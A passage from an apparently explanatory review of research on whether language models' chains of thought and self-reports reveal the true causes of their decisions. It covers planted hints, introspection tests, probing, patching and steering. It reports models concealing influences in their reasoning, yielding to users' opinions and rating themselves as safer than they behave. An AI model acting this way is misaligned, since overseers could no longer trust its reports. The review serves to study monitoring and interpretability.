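The fall may not mean that the models became more open. As Dhoot and colleagues point out, a model may fail to follow a hard hint because it can't work out the answer, or because spelling out the hint makes the model less inclined to follow it. They also found that models often wrote out the working for hints they could have solved without it. This is encouraging for anyone who monitors models, but the need to calculate can't explain the behavior, and further training might remove it.

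Models also differ in how much reasoning they must write out to use a hint. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on multiplication of long numbers by 44 to 56 percentage points, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A cause that one model has to write about may influence a more capable model without appearing in its written reasoning.

This reply probably doesn't apply to ratings of anger or risk. A model can react to an insult or a warning without working anything out, so these causes are more like the professor's opinion than the calculation.

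### Explaining ordinary behaviour

In a planted-hint test, the experimenter already knows the cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with ChatGPT. Another model picked out unexpected behaviour and ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt each time and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

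In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma gave the wrong range in only 1 of 30.

Stated reasons can fail the same test. Qwen3-8B was asked to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. With *Phineas and Ferb* at the top of the list, the model picked it in all 30 responses, and the reason given in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. With the show at the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30. Choosing two shows at random would also include it about 4 times in 30, so there is little sign that the show's popularity affected the choice.

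Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps somebody predict what the model would do with a different prompt. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability. Testing it requires running the edited prompt, but not knowing the true cause of the model's behavior. An explanation can also meet the standard without describing anything inside the model. When Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three tools that interpret a model's activations, it predicted no better than it did from the transcript alone.

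### Training models to predict the effects of edits

If models often omit causes, researchers can try training them to report those causes. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for chains of thought that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed prompt. When the original prompt contained a planted hint, the changed prompt was the same question without the hint. If the prediction failed, the first model rewrote its reasoning to state the hint's influence, and the training favoured the rewritten version.

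In one test, a woman asked whether she had been wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut, and the prompt added that the user thought she hadn't been. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was unacceptable, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered that she hadn't been wrong. On a set of logic questions, the share of hint-influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

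Hase and Potts report a gain of 35 points with planted hints, but only 2 points with a broader set of changes to benchmark questions, such as replacing "most" with "least". The two figures are on different scales. The 35 points are a gain in the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the second model flags and the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. The 2 points are a gain in ordinary accuracy. Still, the gains with the broader changes were clearly weak. On two of the four datasets, they came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from more informative reasoning.

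Hase and Potts also found that the training did not transfer between planted hints and the broader changes. It raised the score for ordinary hints from 34 to 72, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. The models seem to have learned to report a familiar kind of influence rather than to work out what had influenced them.

Karvonen and colleagues got broader transfer by training on the results of their own experiments. Given a transcript, the model had to say whether a particular edit would have changed its behaviour, for example whether it would have described randomNum differently if the parameters had been "a" and "b". Two Qwen models improved on new prompts and on planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. They became about as good as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcript.

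This improvement doesn't show that the models were consulting their own internal states. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. Their accuracy is therefore not evidence of grounding in Lindsey's sense.

Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Before training, Qwen3-8B named the user's opinion as a reason for its moral verdict in 1% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict. After training, it did so in 84% of those cases, but also in 82% of the cases where the opinion had not changed the verdict. The usual planted-hint rate would have shown only the rise from 1% to 84%, because it leaves out answers that the hint didn't change. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B learned to tell the two kinds of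 case apart somewhat better, naming the opinion in 61% of the cases where it had changed the verdict and 31% of those where it hadn't.

### Predicting the effect of missing information

A model may also have to judge the importance of something it hasn't seen. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten models that take both images and text. In one task, a model named a film's genres from either a plot summary or a poster. It then predicted what it would answer with both, and said whether the input it had was enough. The researchers then supplied the missing input.

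On the film task, the median share of answers that changed was 70.1%. The median share predicted to change was at most 9.6% on each of the four tasks. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and no answers changed in the other two.

Taken alone, these figures make the models look worse than they are. To predict a change, a model had to name its new answer. A model that hasn't seen the poster can't know which genre the poster will suggest, so its current answer may be the best single guess even when some change is likely. The film task also counted any difference in the set of genres as a change, and the prompts for the before and after answers were worded differently.

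The statements about sufficiency are better evidence, because a model can report that it needs more information without guessing what that information will be. The models rarely did so, even when the missing input then changed their answer. But their predictions also depended on the wording of the question. The prompt included a remark that it was normal to repeat the current answer when the other input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed that remark for two models, the median share of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, still well below the share of answers that actually changed.

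### Unmentioned causes in a mediation analysis

A mediation analysis can divide an effect only among the variables it includes. If a model never mentions a cause, its ratings and stated reasons provide no variable for that cause, so the analysis attributes the cause's effect to something else.

Return to the model that screens payments. Suppose the warning leads to refusals only because it suggests that the user wants them, and the model never says so. Let X be the warning, S the strength of that suggestion and Y the tendency to refuse:

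S = X + e

Y = S

The total effect of X is 1. The model reports only how risky the payment seems. If its rating is R = X + u, with e and u independent and each with variance 1, the rating doesn't predict refusals among prompts with the same warning status. So b is zero, and the analysis counts the whole effect as direct.

Now suppose that prompts which suggest more strongly that the user wants a refusal also sound riskier, so that R = X + 0.5e + u. Among prompts with the same warning status, R has variance 1.25 and its covariance with Y is 0.5. Then b = 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, so rated risk appears to mediate 40% of the effect, although perceived risk did not influence any decision.

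However, reasoning can carry the influence of a cause it doesn't name, so crediting the text isn't always a mistake. In the loan experiment, remarks about financial strain carried much of the effect of nationality. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* measures this for planted hints. It measures the direct effect by having the model answer the hinted question with the chain of thought it wrote without the hint, and the indirect effect by having the model answer the plain question with the chain of thought it wrote with the hint.

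The analysis used chains of thought that didn't mention the hint. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in all three smaller models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger when the hint was an answer in the question's metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger when it was a pattern of black squares marking the answers. Some indirect effect is to be expected, as it was when Macar and colleagues moved hint-influenced reasoning between prompts.

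The same paper argues that such omissions often make an explanation incomplete rather than false. When Gemma-3-4b answered each question many times, the estimated chance that at least one of 16 hint-following responses mentioned the professor was close to 90%. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its responses would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A mediation study usually has one report for each decision, so the relevant measure is how often a single report includes the cause.

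An experimenter who suspects a cause the model didn't mention can vary it separately. In the payment example, half of the prompts with the warning and half of those without it could say that the user has no preference about the outcome. If the warning no longer produces refusals in the prompts that say this, the model was probably responding to the user's apparent wishes, even if the regression attributes much of the effect to rated risk.

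## Comparing stated reasons with the weights inferred from choices

People, too, leave out causes of their decisions when they explain them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments showing this and argued that people mostly explain their behaviour using general theories about what causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their main evidence was that people outside the experiments often gave the same explanations.

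In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she was, and said how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements.

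For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects of the five facts, but the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For the other three judgements, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

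The experiment provides limited evidence, since each correlation rests on five facts. It also compares group averages, and each reader saw only one version of the file, so it can't show what influenced any individual reader. But the standard is a good one, and it matters even more for language models, which have read a great deal about what people care about. A model that says rent matters more to it than the colour of the front door is probably right, but anybody else would probably guess that correctly too.

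People's stated reasons match their choices more closely when they make many choices of the same kind. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then rate how much they cared about each attribute. The correlation between a person's ratings and the weights inferred from that person's choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Decision scientists, in a sample of 147, had predicted 0.44 for homes.

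Morris and colleagues then recruited observers, showed each one all the choices of one earlier participant, and paid them more for more accurate guesses about that participant's weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.17 lower than the deciders' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. Deciders therefore knew something that other people couldn't work out from their choices. They may have drawn on memories of earlier choices or theories about their own tastes, rather than on knowledge of the decision process itself. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

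The two results are compatible. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked influences that nobody would suspect, while Morris and colleagues listed every attribute in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

### Recovering weights from choices

Suppose a model chooses between flats A and B, which differ in natural light and quiet. For each attribute, let d be A's value minus B's, divided by the attribute's range, so d = 0.5 means that A is better by half the range. If p is the probability of choosing A, a logistic regression assumes that:

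log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂

When flat A is brighter than the other flat by half the range and equally quiet, the model chooses it 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73/0.27 = 2.7 and the log-odds are about 1, so w₁ = 1/0.5 = 2. When A is quieter by half the range and equally bright, the model chooses it 62% of the time. The log-odds are then about 0.5, so w₂ = 0.5/0.5 = 1. Brightness therefore counts twice as much as quietness. The weights also predict new choices. If A is brighter by half the range but noisier by the full range, the log-odds are 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, and the model should choose each flat half the time.

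Usually all the attributes differ at once, and the regression finds the weights that best fit all the choices. If the experimenter sets the attribute values at random, the weights estimate causal effects, unlike the coefficient b in a mediation analysis. They summarise how choices respond to the attributes, so a weight of 2 for light doesn't mean the model stores that number.

The regression can also misrepresent how the decision is made. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants combined graded weights as the regression assumes. The others used shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute, so the researchers fitted several kinds of model to each person's choices.

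### Preferences that nobody could guess

If a model has ordinary preferences, an accurate report of them may just reflect common sense. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training random preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 tasks in which the model chose on behalf of a character, with each character assigned one kind of choice, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. The options in each task had five attributes with random weights from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices for each character without showing them the weights.

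The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used a regression to infer the weights behind those choices. The inferred weights had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate context windows, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily the models had weighted each attribute, without letting them state a choice. They averaged ten of these reports for each character.

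| Correlation between reported weights and weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

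The original models serve as the outside observers. They had the same general knowledge as the trained models but could report almost nothing about the new preferences, so the trained models' accuracy must come from their training on choices. For the third row, the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters and tested on the other half.

Plunkett and colleagues describe the reports as quantitative, but a model could reach these correlations by knowing only whether each attribute counts for or against an option. If the true weights were spread evenly from −100 to 100, a model that got every direction right and reported equally large weights for all attributes would reach a correlation of 0.87. Getting about 81% of the directions right would give 0.54, and about 93% would give 0.75.

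The last two rows concern 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Plunkett and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the training made the models better at explaining their decisions in general. This test is weaker, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports, and there was no outside observer for comparison. The training may also have taught the models how to use the scale. Suppose a model prefers quiet flats but gives noise a weight of 80, meaning that noise matters a lot. The sign is wrong, and learning to write −80 would raise the correlation without giving the model any new knowledge of its preferences.

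Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly, without introspecting when it answers.

A model can learn a preference without being able to report it. When Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models of five sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, all of them learned to choose well, but only the largest began to describe its new preferences accurately. After training, the 4-billion and 8-billion models gave reports that were opposite to their choices, which remains unexplained. The 14-billion model reported its preferences badly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suspect that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference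 early enough in the network for its existing language machinery to use.

### Naming the most important attribute

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied preferences that the models already had. Four kinds of model, each with and without extended reasoning, chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model gave its choice and then the attribute it said had mattered most, as in "B. Safety".

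The researchers fitted a regression to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others, where it correctly predicted 80.4% of the choices. They defined the driver of a choice as the attribute whose weight times difference (w × d) most favoured the option the regression predicted. The model named this attribute 61.0% of the time.

That figure partly reflects the definition of the driver. In about 20% of cases, the regression predicts A but the model chooses B. The driver is then an attribute on which A is better, so it can hardly match the model's stated reason for choosing B. Without those cases, agreement is about 76% (0.610/0.804).

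But guessing would also match often, because in many cases only one or two attributes favour the chosen option. If the levels are drawn evenly and a model always chooses the option that is better on more attributes, randomly naming one of the attributes that favour its choice would match the driver about 59% of the time. So the models' reports contain some information beyond what is needed to justify the choice, though less than one might infer from the 76% alone.

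Some of the disagreements are near ties between the top two attributes. When the driver was redefined so that it had to favour the option the model chose, the model named an attribute other than the driver in 42% of the cases where the top two were closest and in 11% of the cases where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni also asked each model, in a fresh context window, to score how decisive each attribute was, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3% of the time. The two methods aren't fully comparable, because the highest score could go to an attribute that favoured either option. Still, having just made the choice doesn't seem to have helped the models much in explaining it.

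A disagreement between a model's report and a regression on its choices doesn't by itself show which is wrong. The researchers took 314 cases in which the model named a different attribute from the one the regression identified, and removed each attribute from the prompt in turn. Removing the regression's attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the model's. The regression was better at identifying what influenced the choices, although the stated reasons often influenced them too.

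### Comparing a model with AI in general

The evidence so far does not show how an outsider's predictions would compare on behaviour that people worry about, such as lying under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made that comparison with nine behavioural tests and 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. One test measured, for each exam subject, how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. The model had to predict these rates, and the score was the correlation between predicted and actual rates across subjects.

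| What the predictor was given | Model asked about itself | Model asked about capable AI in general | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models, about themselves) |
| The model's own measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | – | 0.28 (a fixed analyst, Claude Sonnet 4) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models, about themselves) |

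A model's answers about itself were never the best predictor of its behaviour. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's estimate of how often it would give up a correct answer was 0% for every subject, which counts as a score of zero because the estimates don't distinguish between subjects.

Comparing individual models with the 0.35 is a little unfair, because that figure comes from averaging many models' answers, and averaging removes noise. It is better to compare each model's answers with its own behaviour and with the behaviour of every other model. These correlations were 0.27 and 0.25 respectively, so a model's description of itself fitted other models almost as well as it fitted that model. Karvonen and colleagues found something similar when they trained two models to predict each other's behaviour.

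Asking about the model itself did change the answers in one way. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general when given only a description, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models report what they have learned from text about AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour.

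The researchers also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. This improved some narrow predictions but also changed the models' behaviour, so the trained models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ mainly in whether an outsider could have known the answer. Common knowledge doesn't help anyone predict random preferences, so even a moderate correlation between stated and inferred weights stands out. Much of the behaviour in Blandfort and Pawar's tests is common to many models, so an outsider with a good general theory of AI assistants could predict it. They estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy across subjects is specific to a model.

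This doesn't explain everything, because the share was as high as 97% on tests in which the model acted as an airline's customer-service agent. With the exact questions, models' answers about themselves predicted their conduct on these tests somewhat better than answers to a question about AI in general (correlations of 0.11 and 0.22, against −0.09 and 0.02). But other models' answers about themselves predicted it about as well (0.24 and 0.21), and each correlation covered only seven conditions.

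The questions also differ in difficulty. Macbeth's preferences amount to five numbers that the model has practised applying 50 times, and the prompt lists all five attributes. To predict how often it will give in to users on questions about law, a model has to summarise what it would do across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network represents such a rate, so the model may have no internal value to report. Models also tend to deny that they would lie or misuse a tool, a tendency that doesn't affect their answers about Macbeth's preferences for ceilings.

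Freedman and Toni's study falls in between. The attributes are in the prompt and the choices are simple, but the preferences are the models' own. Because the models must choose one attribute, their answers are scored as right or wrong even when the trade-off is close, so the study's 61% can't be compared with a correlation of 0.54.

### What accuracy adds to a mediation claim

In the payment example, the weight of the warning is how strongly it pushes the model towards refusing. That weight is the same whether or not a particular prompt contains the warning, so it can't be a mediator that carries the warning's effect to the decision. If the model says that it takes warnings very seriously, and a regression on its choices also gives them a large weight, we know that the model can report the size of the effect, but not whether the effect passes through perceived risk, through the user's apparent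 wishes or through neither.

If a model can report its weights better than an outsider can guess them, its reports contain information about its decisions, which makes it more plausible that its risk ratings do too. If it can't, a researcher has less reason to treat those ratings as measurements, particularly when they match the effect anyone would expect a warning to have.

But the information in a model's report may not come from the decision it is explaining. Nisbett and Wilson discussed clinical psychologists and stockbrokers whose stated weights partly matched the weights inferred from their judgements. They pointed out that these people had studied rules for making such judgements, and could probably have stated the weights before making any. Similarly, a model may have learned that it is cautious about payments and give that reason every time, even when it refuses a particular payment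 because of the word "urgent". Its report would then describe its general tendency correctly but give the wrong reason for that refusal.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, cite this possibility of stored self-knowledge in discussing the random-preference experiment. The experiment can't exclude it, because the models made their choices and their reports in different context windows, and the researchers averaged the reports for each character. Averaging gives a better estimate of a stable preference but removes the differences between decisions that a mediation analysis depends on. Reports could match the weights perfectly across 100 characters and still be unrelated to how the decisions varied for any one character.

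Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states as states. They show that a test can easily fail the first condition. In an earlier experiment, models had to predict labels computed from their own activations. The labels described whether a model relied on its own knowledge or on a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B predicted up to 54% of them correctly. A simple classifier that saw only the true answer and the false one, such as "Paris" and "Rome", reached up to 57%, although it probably learned from more examples than the 30 the model had.

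Their second condition is stricter than a mediation claim needs. A thermometer measures temperature without representing it as temperature, and a risk rating could measure perceived risk in the same way. The rating only has to depend on the state that affects the decision.

A model could describe its preferences accurately through a mechanism separate from the one it uses to choose, so it is hard to infer a shared mechanism from accurate reports. Atkinson and colleagues call such a model a "correct confabulator". In their study, accurate reporters shared more components between choosing and reporting than inaccurate ones on average, but some shared few. The researchers treat a large overlap as good evidence of accurate reporting, but they don't treat a small one as good evidence against it.

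An experimenter could look for stored self-knowledge by changing how a model weighs attributes in a single decision. Suppose a model choosing between flats usually gives light twice the weight of quiet, and a few words in the prompt that seem unrelated to flats reverse this. A report drawn from stored knowledge would still put light first, while one that depends on the current decision should put quiet first. The words must have an effect that outsiders can't predict, since any reader could guess the effect of a sentence about working night shifts. If the report changes along with the choices, it depends on something in the present context, though the words could still affect the report by a route that bypasses the preference.

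## Evidence from probing, activation patching and steering

When a report and a decision both depend on the same words in a prompt, comparing texts can't always show how those words affected each one. The effects pass through the model's activations, which researchers can record and change in any model whose weights they have. They can read a variable from the activations (probing), copy activations from one run into another (activation patching) or shift them in a chosen direction (steering).

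### Probing

To make a probe for anger, a researcher runs a model on many angry and calm texts, records the activations at one layer and fits a simple classifier that tells the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new texts, the activations at that layer contain information that separates angry texts from calm ones.

The classifier is often only a direction in activation space. Martorell and Bianchi, for example, had models answer neutral questions in either a happy or a sad manner, and based their probe on the difference between the average activations for the happy and sad replies. They could then score any later reply by how far its activations lay in the happy direction.

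The meaning of a probe's accuracy depends on where in the text the researcher reads the activations. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) trained probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that takes images, to sort photographs into happy, sad, fearful and neutral. At the last token of the prompt, accuracy was 25% (chance) at layer 0 and 71% at layer 22. At the first token of the answer, it was already 66% at layer 0, because that token itself reveals the answer. Similarly, a probe for anger that reads the activations just after a written rating could be detecting the rating. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their readings after the question may partly reflect the number the model is about to write, because those readings come from the same pass that produces the rating.

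Even a well-placed probe shows only that information is present in the activations. A model that screens payments might register whether a warning is in capital letters, and a probe could read this perfectly even if it has no effect on the decision. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues warn in their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024, revised 2025) that parts of a network often correlate with a concept without mediating it, so probing can return many false positives. A powerful probe may also itself compute the concept from other information in the activations.

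The payment analysis could replace the written rating with a probe for perceived risk, read before the model is asked any question. This would avoid measurement reactivity, but the probe readings aren't experimentally assigned either, so the problem with b remains.

### Patching as a mediation analysis

Activation patching takes three runs. In the payment example, the researcher first runs the original prompt, which contains the warning, and saves the activations of one component. For the second run, the researcher replaces the warning with a harmless sentence of the same length. The third run uses this altered prompt again, but the researcher overwrites that component's activations with the saved ones.

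Let the score be the log-odds of refusing the payment, so that 0 means an even chance. If the score is 3.0 in the original run, −1.0 in the altered run and 2.0 after patching, then:

share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (2.0 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 75%

This patching experiment is a mediation analysis in which the researcher sets the mediator. With X = 1 for the warning and M for the component's activations, the patched run gives Y(0, M(1)), one of the crossed terms that an ordinary experiment never observes. The indirect effect is Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 3.0, and the remaining 1.0 is the direct effect. The calculation doesn't have to assume sequential ignorability for the mediator, because the researcher chose the value of M in each run.

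The percentage still depends on the scale. If the model can only refuse or approve, the three scores correspond to refusal probabilities of 95%, 27% and 88%, and the patch restores about 90% of the difference in probability.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In their example, the probabilities were 3.1% for "he" and 22.4% for "she", a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.

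Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect of a neuron, a single number in the activations, by leaving "nurse" in the sentence and giving the neuron the value it took after "man". They measured the direct effect by changing the word and holding the neuron at its old value. They did the same with attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. On sentences that tested whom a pronoun referred to, changing 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

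Results of this kind are hard to compare across studies. Rocchetti and Ferrara argue in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models* that the effect measures have no absolute scale, so researchers can rank the components of one model more reliably than they can compare bias between two models.

### Choosing what to patch

Mueller and colleagues organise their survey around the choice of mediator. Whole layers are few and easy to test, but each carries much unrelated information, and patching one at every position fully restores any effect.

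Single neurons are more precise, but one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as animal names and one-digit numbers. A concept may also be spread over many neurons, and n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, can capture such a concept, but there are infinitely many of them, so researchers need labelled examples or further training to find a good one. Some concepts don't fit a single direction. Mueller and colleagues mention circular representations of the days of the week and recommend more work on such mediators.

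A patch that restores 75% of an effect doesn't reveal what the patched activations represent. Researchers try to test this with causal abstraction. They write down a small causal graph, match each variable in it to some of the model's activations, and check whether swapping those activations between prompts changes the output as the graph predicts.

For the payment model, the graph might show that either a warning or an unusual amount raises perceived risk, which leads to refusal. The researcher would save the proposed risk activations from a prompt with an unusual amount and no warning, then copy them into a prompt with neither. If these activations represent perceived risk, refusals should rise about as much as when the activations come from a prompt with a warning. If only activations from prompts with a warning increase refusals, they probably represent the warning itself. Passing this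 test would be better evidence for perceived risk than any single patch, though the researcher still has to think of the right graph.

### Dormant pathways and backup components

Patching a direction can also produce an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) calls this an interpretability illusion.

A component might, for example, output two numbers. The first is 1 with the warning and −1 without it, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 in all ordinary prompts, though later layers would produce a refusal if it rose to 1. Patching either number alone does nothing. A researcher looking for the direction with the largest effect might choose the diagonal, along which both numbers rise together. The warned activations are (1, 0) and the unwarned ones are (−1, 0), so patching along the diagonal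 changes the unwarned ones to (0, 1). The model then refuses, even though the warning never affects the decision through this component. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the warning acts here, because the patch uses the difference in the first number to change the second.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations that everyone would accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. Their reply casts doubt on how common the problem is, but the arithmetic in the example is still correct. An easy way to check for an illusion is to patch the whole component as well. In the example, this gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the decision. When patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the component that contains it, there is reason to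 suspect an illusion.

Backup components cause the opposite error. Mueller and colleagues note that when researchers disable an attention head, other heads sometimes compensate. Suppose two heads carry the warning and either is enough to produce a refusal. Copying one head's output from the warned run into the unwarned run restores 100% of the effect, but replacing one head's output in the warned run with its output from the unwarned run removes 0%. Both figures are correct indirect effects, measured at different values of the treatment. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that neither head mattered.

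### Steering

Steering doesn't need a second prompt. The researcher takes a direction v, often the difference between average activations on two sets of texts, and adds it to the activations h at chosen layers while the model reads or writes:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how far steering shifts the activations, and a negative α shifts them in the opposite direction. If decisions change as α changes, then shifting the activations this way is enough to alter the decisions.

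The main risk of steering is that it pushes activations beyond anything the model would produce by itself. In Zhou's model, the activations had an average length of about 244 to 391 at the relevant layers, while the emotion directions had lengths of 33 to 59. Scaling a direction to the length of the activations, as some researchers do, would have made the push about seven times as large as the natural difference in activations between emotional and neutral photographs.

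Strong steering can break the model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered a model away from altruism in games where it divided up to $100. Moderate steering made it slightly more selfish, but stronger steering made it offer more. At the extremes, the model sometimes gave reasons that didn't match its choice, or switched between English and Chinese. So if a model rejects an unfair offer under strong "anger" steering, it may be only because it can no longer compare sums of money.

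Steering along a single direction can also change more than one behavior. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), steering along an arousal direction changed both how often models refused requests and how often they were sycophantic. Arousal might be a common cause of both, or the direction might mix several properties that have little to do with arousal.

Controls help with both problems. Researchers can add a random direction of the same length, or ask placebo questions that the state shouldn't affect. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a direction from a game about giving money away and tested it in a trust game. Adding the direction raised the model's average investment from 16.4% of its money to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. The same steering hardly changed the answers to three placebo questions, so it hadn't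 simply made the model prefer larger numbers.

### Emotion in economic games

In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered models of up to 8 billion parameters towards anger, joy, fear, disgust, sadness and surprise. They derived the steering directions from descriptions of real events that people had labelled by emotion. The steered models made choices in seven kinds of game, set in the board game Diplomacy, the video game StarCraft II and ordinary workplaces.

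They used two measures. Drift is the average size of the change in a decision, as a share of the possible range, whichever way it goes. Aligned drift counts a change as positive if it goes the way research on people predicts, and as negative if it goes the other way. These are averages over the emotions and games for four of the models, without a chain of thought:

| Model | Drift, emotion | Drift, random direction | Aligned drift, emotion | Aligned drift, random direction |
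|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 | 0.001 |
| Phi-4 4B | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.074 | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Steering in a random direction moved decisions about as far as steering in an emotion direction. This suggests that almost any steering of this size would produce the pervasive vulnerability that Lin and colleagues attribute to emotion steering. Aligned drift is better evidence for an effect of emotion. It was near zero for random directions and clearly positive for some models under emotion steering, though still small, at about 7% of the range for Llama and Phi.

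The effect was larger in the ultimatum game, where the model accepts or rejects another player's offer. Of the seven games, this is the closest to the fairness game in *Outraged AI*. Aligned drift was 0.332 for Zamba2 2.7B and 0.163 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, but only 0.015 for Gemma-3 4B. Nobody asked the models to rate their feelings during these games, so an emotion direction can change such decisions without a written rating, though whether it does seems to depend heavily on the model.

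Steering strength made no difference to some models. The smallest Gemma model had a drift of 0.304 at both the weakest and the strongest setting. If the emotion had influenced its choices, the drift should have grown when Lin and colleagues steered more strongly, so the model would probably drift in response to any disturbance.

In 18 of 23 models, drift was larger when the model wrote a chain of thought. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect of an early push builds up over a longer text. In a Qwen3 reasoning model, longer reasoning also contained more emotional words, but this is a correlation, and text length could explain both the extra words and the extra drift.

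### Fear and the threshold for calling a hazard

Zhou's October 2026 study applied an emotion direction to a task unrelated to emotion. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given photographs of buildings after an earthquake and wrote a structured description of the damage. Given this description, similar past cases and safety rules, it then labelled the building Green, Yellow or Red, where Red means unsafe.

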